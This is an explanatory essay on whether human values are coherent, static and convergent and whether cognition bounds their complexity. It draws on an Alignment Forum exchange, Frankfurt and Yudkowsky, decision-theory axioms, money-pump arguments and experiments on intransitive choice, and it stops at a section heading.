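# Are Human Values Coherent, Static and Convergent, and Does Human Cognition Limit Their Complexity?

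## What the four claims say

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, such as the company of friends, fair treatment, or being out of pain. People often speak of them as one set, as when someone asks whether a law or a new technology fits "human values". People who speak this way tend to make four claims together, though each could be true without the others. The first is that values are coherent, meaning that they contain no conflicts that would prevent anyone from summarizing them in one consistent ranking. The second is that they are static, meaning that they change over time only because of new beliefs or new circumstances. The third is that they are convergent, meaning that people who start from different places, or reflect in different ways, would end up with the same values. The fourth is that values can be no more complex than the minds that produce them.

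All four claims come from a short exchange of comments in 2025 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. The pseudonymous writer Q Home (2025) had argued in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that people by default care only about things they could fairly easily comprehend or influence. David Manheim, a researcher, disagreed, and Q Home guessed that he was using "values" to mean whatever people would settle on after learning without limit. Manheim replied that he meant "what humans actually pursue today when given the options", and that he was not convinced that values in this sense are static or coherent, much less that people would converge. Q Home granted that values can be incoherent and fluid and need not converge, but argued that the complexity of human cognition must limit them because human cognition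 produces them, and asked whether this was not "trivially true".

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a "value", and whether the four claims are true depends on the answer. TsviBT, another commenter in the thread, told Q Home that the post was only about short-term implementations of human values, not the values themselves. Q Home thought this was too strict a standard for a "value". Manheim's standard was looser than either of theirs.

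### Pursued, endorsed and extrapolated values

Anna, a hypothetical smoker of twenty years, wants to quit. Her pursued values are what she goes after when she has the options in front of her, which most evenings is a cigarette. Her endorsed values are what she says, on present reflection, she wants to be moved by, and she says she would be glad never to want a cigarette again. Her extrapolated values are what she would want after an idealised process of learning and reflection. These are harder to determine because nobody has ever gone through that process. She might still want to quit, or she might decide, knowing everything about what smoking does to her health and adds to her evenings, that her evening cigarettes are worth the harm.

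"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is about the gap between pursuing and endorsing. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes his two main cases, an unwilling addict and a wanton addict. Both want to take the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves her, while the wanton addict doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt called wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he held that a person exercises freedom of the will in bringing her will into line with such volitions. Anna is an unwilling addict. The endorsed reading would be empty for a wanton, at least for desires about the drug, since he has no view about which of them should move him.

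Manheim focuses on what people pursue because he thinks they judge what they want at the moment of choosing, through brain processes they don't understand. The reasons they give come afterwards and mostly play no part in the choice. If he is right, Anna's breakfast speech is poor evidence of what she values. But she also acts on it by buying nicotine patches and asking her friends not to offer her cigarettes, so even if we look only at what she does, she pursues conflicting things.

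The extrapolated reading usually starts from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what a very powerful AI should aim at. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B, and giving him box A would not help him much. The essay then extends the idea from correcting one missing fact to asking what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. In a later example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and gives a public-spirited reason, but his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified at the plan if that hatred faded. On this reading, the killing is not part of what Fred values, even though he decided on it.

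Yudkowsky distinguishes extrapolations by distance. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained, medium if agreement would take long education and argument, and long if the present person would find the result incomprehensible. If Anna wrongly believes that her brand of cigarettes is harmless, telling her may be enough. If she would need ten years and a different circle of friends to see her smoking as a mistake, it is less clear that the extrapolated values are hers. Extrapolated wishes can contradict themselves, which Yudkowsky calls muddle, as with someone who would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not. They can also be unpredictable or random, which he calls spread.

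In *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher Lewis (1999) gives a more compact version, in which values are exactly those things that we would be inclined to value if the conditions for valuing were ideal. He adds that this leaves open, among other questions, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Anna might reflect at her doctor's or on the third day of withdrawal, and it is not obvious which of these is closer to ideal. If "we" means Anna alone, the definition yields her values, but if it means everybody, it yields values only where everybody's dispositions agree. On this second reading, there are no human values without some convergence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, takes a middle course, in which an AI would act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the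 same things. Convergence can therefore be partial, since nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips and yet agree on little else.

Each of the four claims can be true of Anna on one reading and false on another. Her values are incoherent if we mean what she pursues, because she buys cigarettes in the evening and nicotine patches in the morning. If we mean what she endorses, they are coherent, at least about smoking, because she gives the same answer whenever anyone asks.

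Suppose next that at twenty-five she liked being a smoker and knew the risks as well as she does now. Her endorsed values have since changed, and new information does not explain the change. But if an afternoon of honest thought at twenty-five would have led her to the view she holds today, her extrapolated values were the same all along.

Anna also has a brother who smokes as much as she does and doesn't want to stop, so the two disagree in what they endorse. After ideal reflection they might agree, or he might still prefer smoking to an extra decade of life. We can't tell which from his current behavior.

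The bound on complexity looks safest for pursued values, because Anna's present brain produces all her choices. It is much less safe for extrapolated values, because the idealised process adds knowledge and thinking power that her brain does not have. A commenter, TristanTrim, raised this point with Q Home, writing that he would like to improve his mind in ways that would give him more finely articulated preferences, which might lead to even finer ones. Q Home answered that the principle needed to hold only for people's current values. That is a fair answer for Q Home's purpose, which was to keep AI systems from disturbing those values, but it leaves anyone who thinks extrapolated values are the real ones without the bound.

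### Preferences, utility and description length

The four claims use a few technical terms. A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another. In their short 2023 introduction, *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish strict preference (wanting one thing more than another), indifference (wanting both equally) and weak preference (wanting one at least as much as the other).

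There is no agreement on what sort of fact a preference is. Many economists have used the word as shorthand for behaviour, so that someone strictly prefers tea to coffee if and only if she never takes coffee when tea is also on offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the economists who removed pleasure and pain from the theory in the 1930s still took preferences to be real mental evaluations. Strohmaier and Messerli also take the mental view, arguing that if "she prefers tea" only redescribes what she drinks, it cannot explain why she drinks it. On the behavioural view, if Anna always takes the cigarette, she prefers it, and there is no more to say about that choice. The mental view leaves open whether the purchase expressed her preference or overrode it. Manheim's definition is close to the behavioural view but doesn't quite fit it, because he also discusses the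 mechanisms behind the choices.

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that U(A) > U(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Such numbers exist only if the preferences meet certain conditions. In particular, they must not run in a circle, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a university applicant who assigns a value of 20 to applying and getting in, −10 to applying in vain, and 0 to not applying. With a 40 per cent chance of success, applying is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she should apply. If she learns that the chance is only 30 per cent, applying is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, so she should not apply. Her preference between the two acts has reversed, although she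 values each outcome the same as before.

This is the difference between what Strohmaier and Messerli call derived and fundamental preferences. Other writers call these instrumental values, which a person holds for the sake of something else, and terminal values, which she holds for their own sake. A rough test is to keep asking why she wants something. If Anna smokes to calm down, and would gladly give it up if a walk calmed her just as well, the cigarette is instrumental and the calm may be terminal. Eventually she will run out of reasons and say that she just likes one thing more than another. Only a change in these fundamental preferences counts against the claim that values are static, and it is often hard to tell whether they have changed.

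A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as Anna's wish not to want cigarettes. As Yudkowsky writes, "We may want things we don't want to want."

One exact measure of complexity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The measure can be counterintuitive. TristanTrim gave the example of the Mandelbrot set, which a few lines of code can draw even though its boundary shows new detail at every magnification. For each point c, the program starts from z = 0, repeatedly replaces z with z² + c, and keeps the point if z stays bounded. If human values were like that, they would have a short description, but satisfying them could still require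 very specific conditions in the world. Q Home replied that the post relied on a different measure of simplicity, closer to how easily people can understand or influence a thing. Values with a low description length may therefore still be hard to understand or satisfy.

### How far the claims are independent

A man who all his life prefers Bowie to Britney Spears, Britney Spears to the Bee Gees, and the Bee Gees to Bowie has static preferences, but they aren't coherent. A woman who lives for adventure in her twenties, for her children in her thirties and for her garden in her forties may have coherent values at every age without having static ones. Two scholars might each think for as long as thinking helps and reach stable, consistent views that still don't converge, with one valuing knowledge above everything and the other kindness.

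Values could be limited in complexity without being coherent, static or convergent. A ten-line program could print one circular set of preferences today and a different one tomorrow, while a copy with another starting number printed sets that never matched the original's. Values could also be coherent, static and convergent without being limited in complexity, though not in humans. A population of imaginary beings could all rank an infinite list of options in the same order, one that follows no rule, and keep that ranking however long they reflected. No finite mind could produce such values. In the table, "open" means that the case doesn't settle the point.

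| Case | Coherent | Static | Convergent | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same circular tastes for life | no | yes | open | yes |
| A consistent ranking that changes every decade | yes | no | open | yes |
| Two people who settle on different values | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A short program with shifting, circular output | no | no | no | yes |
| An infinite, patternless ranking that all share | yes | yes | yes | no |

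The four claims are not completely independent. Whether a person's values look incoherent or unstable can depend on how short a period an observer considers. Anna, who wants cigarettes in the evening and patches in the morning, has either one contradictory set of wants or a consistent set that changes twice a day. Most people would choose the first description because they see a craving that comes and goes as a circumstance, not a change in what she cares about, but that already involves a judgement about which of her wants are the real ones. Convergence is also linked to stability, because someone whose reflection never settles has no end point for others to share.

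Coherence also affects how complex values can be. Specifying a strict ranking of 100 films takes at most about 525 bits, however arbitrary the person's taste. If her preferences can be circular, describing them can take up to 4,950 bits, one for each pair of films. Contradictory values can therefore take far more information to describe than consistent ones, though they don't have to, as the ten-line program shows.

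Manheim's "much less" implies that convergence is the most doubtful of the claims he listed. He may be right, but doubts about coherence are not by themselves reasons to doubt convergence. Yudkowsky assumed that any human being is inconsistent under reflection, and he still proposed looking for where extrapolated wishes agree. People whose wants conflict today might resolve those conflicts, and might all do so in the same way. We can't tell whether they would from evidence that their present choices conflict.

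## What it takes for values to be coherent

The conflict between Anna's cigarettes and her nicotine patches is easy to see, but other conflicts show up only when someone compares several of a person's preferences. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs, preferences and choices fit together, look for such conflicts using exact conditions called axioms. Completeness, transitivity and independence apply to the preferences a person has at one time. Another condition, consistency over time, applies to how her preferences at different times fit together.

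### Four conditions and a theorem

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a violinist is offered a teaching post in her home town and an orchestra seat abroad. If she prefers neither and isn't indifferent between them, her preferences have a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. On the behavioural view of preference there can be no gap, because whatever the violinist ends up doing is what she prefers. This makes pursued values complete by definition, though endorsed values may still have gaps.

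Preferences are transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. He prefers less sugar when he can't taste the difference, so he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three lumps to one, which makes his preferences circular. If he cared only about taste, he would violate transitivity more mildly. He would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefer three lumps to one. No utility numbers fit this pattern either, since all three cups would need the same number, but the cup with three lumps would also need a higher number than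 the cup with one.

Independence is about risk. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A should also rank a lottery between B and C at least as high as the same lottery with A in place of B. The chance of C is the same in both lotteries, so it shouldn't affect the ranking. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, which Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Giving it to Benjamin is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to him on both heads and tails. A fair toss between the children differs only in that Abigail gets the treat on tails. Since the mother is indifferent between the children, independence implies that she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to Benjamin.

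A person's preferences are consistent over time if, when she prefers one future option to another, she still prefers it when the time comes, unless she has learned something new. If a man sets his alarm for six to go running, but at six would rather sleep despite having learned nothing new, his preferences are inconsistent over time.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that links the first three conditions to utility. The theorem also requires a condition called continuity. If someone ranks A lowest, B in the middle and C highest, continuity means there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. Many people think they violate continuity, because they say no chance of death is small enough to accept for 10 dollars. But the Stanford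 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill.

The theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. A person's preferences over these lotteries meet all four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) if and only if she ranks the lotteries by expected utility for some function u that gives each outcome a number. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of u(outcome) × probability over all the outcomes.

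Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must get 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must get 4. We can choose only the zero point and the size of the unit.

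She need not have consulted any such numbers, since we work them out from her preferences. In a 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky stressed that we infer what someone wants from what they decide. He also thought that humans do not maximise expected utility.

The theorem identifies which preferences expected utility can represent. It doesn't imply that anyone ought to have such preferences, so the mother can accept the proof and go on tossing her coin. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) complains that many writers have missed this. They cite "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than she could have had. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist, and that reading the theorems these writers cite is enough to find the mistake. Anyone who thinks that people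 ought to meet the axioms therefore needs a separate argument.

### The money pump

The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump. A woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and she starts with A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and $1, and she accepts because she prefers C. Next he offers B for C and another $1, and then A for B and another $1. She now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

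Such preferences needn't be bizarre. In Gustafsson's retelling of the first published example, from 1955, a university dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart. The candidate therefore prefers the full professorship to the associate, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full, and the dean charges $20 for each swap.

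The pump works only if she prefers each option enough to give something up for it. This condition is easy to meet. If a dollar is too much, the trader can ask for a cent, and if she doesn't care about money, he can ask for something else she would rather keep.

It is less clear that she has to accept each trade. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. Once she held B, she would pay to get A, so accepting the second offer would bring her back to A with less money. Refusing it would leave her with C, which she prefers to A. She will therefore refuse the second offer, and knowing this, she can safely accept the first. She pays the trader only once, giving up a dollar and A for C.

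Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a sequence of offers that catches people who look ahead. The woman again starts with A.

1. She may pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap A for C.

At the third step she would take C. The second step is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A minus a dollar. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays. She has paid a dollar for A, which she already owned and could have kept by saying no three times. Gustafsson's book has a longer version in which she pays over a million dollars.

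She might plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson replies that at the third step she prefers C to A and can have C, so refusing goes against her own preference. If making the plan has caused her to prefer A, her preferences are no longer circular, and the argument has succeeded in showing what was wrong with the circular ones. He likewise interprets the finding that people don't let themselves be money-pumped for long as a sign that they have learned this.

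His answer depends on a principle he calls decision-tree separability: whether a person's choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach from here, not on what she planned or passed up earlier. Many people instead keep resolutions partly because they made them, and they aren't obviously confused. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that arguments from losses spread over several choices have any force. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes this. Still, someone with circular preferences can protect herself only by treating one of them as a temptation to resist, which comes close to admitting that something is wrong with it.

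### Reversals over time

A trader can also profit from someone whose preferences are never circular at any one moment. Suppose a woman values a future reward at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). She values 100 dollars now at 100 and 150 dollars tomorrow at 150/2 = 75, so she takes the 100. If both rewards are 30 days further off, she values the 100 at 100/31, or about 3.2, and the 150 at 150/32, or about 4.7, so she would rather wait for the larger one. Her preference reverses as the month passes, although the rewards and her formula stay the same. A day before the 100 dollars is due, she values both at 50, and on the day itself she wants the 100.

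Impatience alone doesn't produce such reversals. If she took a fixed 20 per cent off for each day of delay, 150 dollars tomorrow would be worth 120 today, and she would prefer it to 100 now. She would still prefer it if both rewards were further away, because each extra day would reduce their values by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. If she took 40 per cent off, the 150 would be worth 90, and she would always prefer the earlier reward. Economists call discounting at a fixed rate exponential, and the kind that produces reversals hyperbolic.

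Thirty days ahead, the trader could charge the first woman a dollar to swap the earlier reward for the later one, since the swap is worth about 1.5 dollars to her. On the day the earlier reward is due, he could charge her another dollar to swap back. She would end up with the same 100-dollar reward she started with, but would have paid 2 dollars. If she saw this coming, she could refuse the first swap, or accept it and ask a friend to keep her from swapping back.

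On each day, her ranking of the two rewards is complete and transitive. She looks incoherent only when we compare her rankings across days, and even then we could say that she consistently applies one fixed rule for valuing rewards. But she can't have a single ranking of the two rewards that guides her both when she plans and when she acts.

### Options that resist ranking

Preferences can conflict, as in circles and reversals, or they can have gaps, where a preference is missing. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that for some pairs of options, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Her first example in *Hard Choices* is someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither is tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie definitely tastier, but the taster may still judge that the pie with cream is no tastier than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been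 equally tasty, the pie with cream would have been tastier than the sorbet. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty, even though neither is tastier than the other.

Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. She uses taste because people have authority over what tastes better to them right now, so it's hard to object that one dessert really is tastier and the person just doesn't know it. The violinist can run the same test on her job offers. If an extra 500 dollars a year for the teaching post makes it a better job but doesn't settle her choice, she wasn't indifferent between the offers.

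Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, have concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Others, such as John Broome, think that "better" is vague, so there is no sharp fact about where it stops applying. Chang has conceded that the small-improvement argument alone is compatible with vagueness, but she gives separate arguments against that reading. If she or Raz is right, no ranking in terms of "at least as good" can cover all options. If Broome is right, such a ranking might exist even though there is no definite fact about which ranking it is.

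A trader can exploit gaps in a person's preferences, but less reliably than circles. Suppose the violinist has the teaching post, may swap it for the orchestra seat, and may then swap that for the teaching post with a dollar less in salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she may make both and lose a dollar, but her preferences don't lead her to make either one. Refusing to swap can also cost her money. If the second swap would have returned her to the teaching post with an extra dollar, she misses out on that dollar by turning down the first.

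*Why not subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts and commitments that fill the gaps. In a comment on the post, Thornley objected that the argument considers only a short-sighted rule, under which an agent with several rankings judges each swap by itself and refuses it if any ranking puts the new option lower. A violinist who looks ahead can take the orchestra seat as a step toward the extra dollar. And if she never accepts something worse than an option she has already turned down, she won't lose the dollar in the first case. She can do both without deciding which job is better.

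Gustafsson has a sequence that is meant to force the loss. The violinist starts with the teaching post and meets up to four choices.

1. She may keep it for a dollar less in salary and end the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may keep it for 2 dollars less.
3. If she refuses again, she may take the orchestra seat.
4. If she refuses that too, she must choose between the teaching post at full salary and the orchestra seat for a dollar less.

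At the last step she might pick either. If she turns down the orchestra seat at the third step, she therefore risks getting it later for a dollar less, and she can't get anything she prefers to it. If she is cautious, she will accept it. At the second step she might go either way, since she has no preference between the orchestra seat and the teaching post for 2 dollars less. Refusing at the first step therefore risks a loss of 2 dollars instead of 1, and again can't lead to anything she prefers. So she gives up the dollar, although she could have kept the teaching post at full salary.

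If the violinist remembers what she has turned down, though, she doesn't need this caution. After refusing the orchestra seat at full salary, she won't accept it for less, and after refusing to give up 1 dollar, she won't give up 2. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it would block his argument, but he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan when one has no preference either way. This dispute is again about whether the past may guide a choice, but here sticking to the plan never makes the violinist act against a preference, because she has none between the two jobs. The case against gaps in preferences is therefore weaker than the case against circular ones.

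According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in not requiring complete preferences, only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other conditions. By this standard the violinist is coherent, since she could consistently rank the jobs either way. The coffee drinker isn't, because adding preferences can't undo a circle. Even complete preferences don't require anyone to have compared everything in advance. Gustafsson likens them to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out each one when asked, though working out preferences takes a person effort.

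### Many values in one ranking

Chang distinguishes incomparability from incommensurability, which is the lack of a common unit of measurement. No common unit measures both an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a person's well-being. Incommensurable things can therefore still be ranked, and someone who cares about many different things (a pluralist about values) can be coherent.

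Whether a person's preferences are coherent can depend on how he combines his values, even when the values themselves stay the same. A man choosing a flat might care about rent, light and the walk to work. If he knows that ten minutes' less walking is worth 80 dollars a month to him, and how much he would pay for a south-facing window, he can rank any number of flats consistently. But if he prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of the three counts, his preferences can form a cycle. Suppose flat A has the lowest rent, then B, then C. B has the most light, then C, then A. C has the shortest walk, then A, then B. He prefers A to B for its rent and walk, B to C for its rent and light, and C to A for its light and walk.

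Some people give one value absolute priority, for instance by refusing to take even the smallest risk of killing an innocent person, whatever the gain. Their rankings can be complete and transitive, but they violate continuity, so assigning each outcome a single utility number cannot represent them. Such a person is incoherent by the theorem's standard, even though their preferences don't contradict each other.

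### Coherence under fine descriptions

The coffee drinker could defend his preferences by saying that three lumps when the alternative is one is a different option from three lumps when the alternative is two. If he describes every cup this way, there are six options instead of three, and each appears in only one comparison, so his preferences can't form a circle. Anyone can explain away any apparent conflict like this, and if that is always allowed, the claim that human values are coherent is true but trivial.

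Sometimes it is right to describe outcomes in more detail. The mother cares about fairness, so for her, Abigail getting the treat after a coin toss is a better outcome than Abigail simply getting it. Once we describe the outcomes this way, she no longer violates the independence axiom. It would be a mistake to call her incoherent because our description left out something that matters to her.

Broome's reply is meant to allow the mother's defence but not the coffee drinker's. In the version Gustafsson quotes, we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if a person may rationally prefer one to the other. A mother may reasonably care whether she was fair to her children, but it is hard to see why anyone should care which other cup was on offer when his own coffee tastes the same and has as much sugar either way. On this test, the drinker's three-lump cups are one outcome, so his preferences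 are still circular. Gustafsson changes the rule slightly, because some outcomes might be so different that rationality requires us neither to prefer one nor to be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would absurdly count such outcomes as the same. Gustafsson would merge outcomes only when rationality requires indifference.

With either rule, we can't tell whether someone is coherent from the pattern of her preferences alone. We also have to judge what it is reasonable to care about, and people will disagree about that. The victim of a money pump might say that she hates being exploited and would give up a preferred option to avoid it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about being exploited for its own sake, because once the victim can no longer keep A for free, the lost chance to do so is a sunk cost, but a proud person might reasonably disagree.

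We can also resist the triviality objection without judging what is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which the right description of what a person's preferences are about may be the one that best balances simplicity against fit with her attitudes as a whole. Adding fairness to the mother's outcomes is a small change that would explain many of her choices. Treating a cup of coffee as a different outcome whenever the alternatives change would fit the coffee drinker's choices perfectly, but the resulting description would be little more than a list of them. Other philosophers accept that we can describe anyone as coherent. They use expected utility to organise what we know of a person's desires and beliefs, not to test whether the person is coherent.

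## How coherent people's choices and moral judgements are

Any set of preferences can look consistent if the options are described finely enough, so experimenters who test for coherence have to decide in advance what counts as the same option. Most use simple gambles with a stated prize and chance of winning, and they treat a gamble as the same option whatever the alternative is. People often choose differently when they face the same pair of gambles twice, so a single circle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, may reflect a slip or a change of mind between trials. The better experiments therefore repeat each choice many times.

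### Circular choices among gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce circular preferences with a series of five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each later one paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 better chance of winning, down to $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Average winnings rose along the series from $1.46 to $1.83. Tversky showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked much alike. He expected some people to ignore these small differences in chance, as the coffee drinker ignores small differences in sugar, and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when they compared the two ends of the series.

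Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed signs of the pattern in a preliminary session. They returned once a week for five weeks and faced each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times in all. One of them took the larger prize in at least 75 per cent of trials for every neighbouring pair, but chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one in 85 per cent of trials. Tversky counted people as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and he judged that in five of them the circles were too strong to be chance. When he explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences had satisfied it.

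The result depended on the gambles. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 met Tversky's screening criterion with the original series, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps in probability. He selected both the participants and the gambles to produce circular preferences, so we can't use his study to estimate how common they are, and he didn't intend it for that purpose.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's data don't show circular preferences even in the participants he selected. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two proposed places is closer. On Monday the alumni centre is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesday the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Friday it is coffee shop, alumni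 centre, library. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's majority standard her preferences are circular, although her ranking is consistent on each day.

A stricter test allows for people like her, whose rankings change. P(x,y) is the proportion of the time that someone chooses x over y. If her ranking is transitive at every moment, then whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. She must do so at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1 of the time, so P(x,z) can't be lower than that. Rearranging gives the triangle inequality: P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1. The professor just passes, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 70 per cent of the time,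 would fail with 1.1. Switching between transitive rankings could not explain those choices.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, only one failed by more than chance would allow. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as coffee and paperback books. Each person made 818 choices. Only one participant failed on the cash gambles, and did so on both sets. Nobody failed on the other prizes. The test usually detects violations, since it correctly rejected about 77 per cent of 1,000 simulated choosers who broke the inequality. Only four of 107 older data sets failed the test, but that evidence is weaker because those data sets pool the choices of many people.

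Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), after comparing more models on five data sets, including Tversky's and Regenwetter's. In their preferred model, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, instead of first giving each gamble a value. This can produce circular preferences if a large difference counts for disproportionately more than several small ones. The data sets cover 116 people, but the original experimenters had screened out 26 before the main test. For 41 of the remaining 90, the evidence strongly favoured a model with circular majority choices. For 27, it favoured a model that also breaks the triangle inequality, so shifting between consistent rankings is a poor explanation of their choices. Only one of these 27 came from Regenwetter's 18 participants, which partly explains why the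 two teams disagree.

Ranyard and colleagues could also predict who would have circular preferences, which suggests that these weren't just accidental slips. Of the 29 people whose choices in a pretest or another part of the experiment pointed to circular preferences, 20 showed them in the main data, compared with 5 of the 31 people without such signs.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum questions Regenwetter's assumption that a person draws a ranking afresh for every choice (Birnbaum 2011, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*). He prefers to estimate how often people err from how often they contradict themselves on the same problem. In *Dominance and transitivity* (Birnbaum 2023), 220 people judged each problem four times, and only about 3 per cent of the patterns were circular after correction for error. He says a sceptic might find this too small to build a theory on. His correction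 doesn't always remove circular patterns, however. He reanalysed an experiment in which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles designed to produce circular choices. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, said that the results of the reanalysis generally supported their original evidence.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the time people take to choose to try to separate preference from error. People are slower and err more when they are close to indifferent, so if circles (such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A) came from error, most should contain at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two earlier experiments, counting a choice as fast if a participant's average time for it was below their median across all choices. Of the circles in people's majority choices, 54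 per cent in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other consisted entirely of fast choices.

They also propose a more exact criterion. A person reveals a preference for x over y if, for every time limit, she chooses x within the limit at least as often as she chooses y within it. One participant chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425, and the 38 per cent chance of $425 over a 35 per cent chance of $450, but chose the 35 per cent chance of $450 over the 41 per cent chance of $400. All three choices in this circle met the criterion. Another participant's choices formed a circle with similar percentages, but they did not all meet the criterion.

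This participant's circle runs the opposite way to those of Tversky's students. He took the better chance when the steps were small and the larger prize when the step was large, so ignoring small differences in probability can't explain every circle. The method also assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Someone who applies a quick rule of thumb could be fast and consistent without caring much about the outcome. Fast circles are good evidence against random error, but they can't show whether a person would stand by her choices if she saw them side by side.

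People violate independence, the axiom about risk, more often than transitivity. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain sum. When the same people chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the 4,000. Both chances in the second problem are a quarter of those in the first, so under independence nobody should switch. Some economists have suggested that noise could produce this pattern, known as the common ratio effect. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied their response-time method to new data and found a systematic preference that noise can't explain.

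### Choosing, pricing and arbitrary numbers

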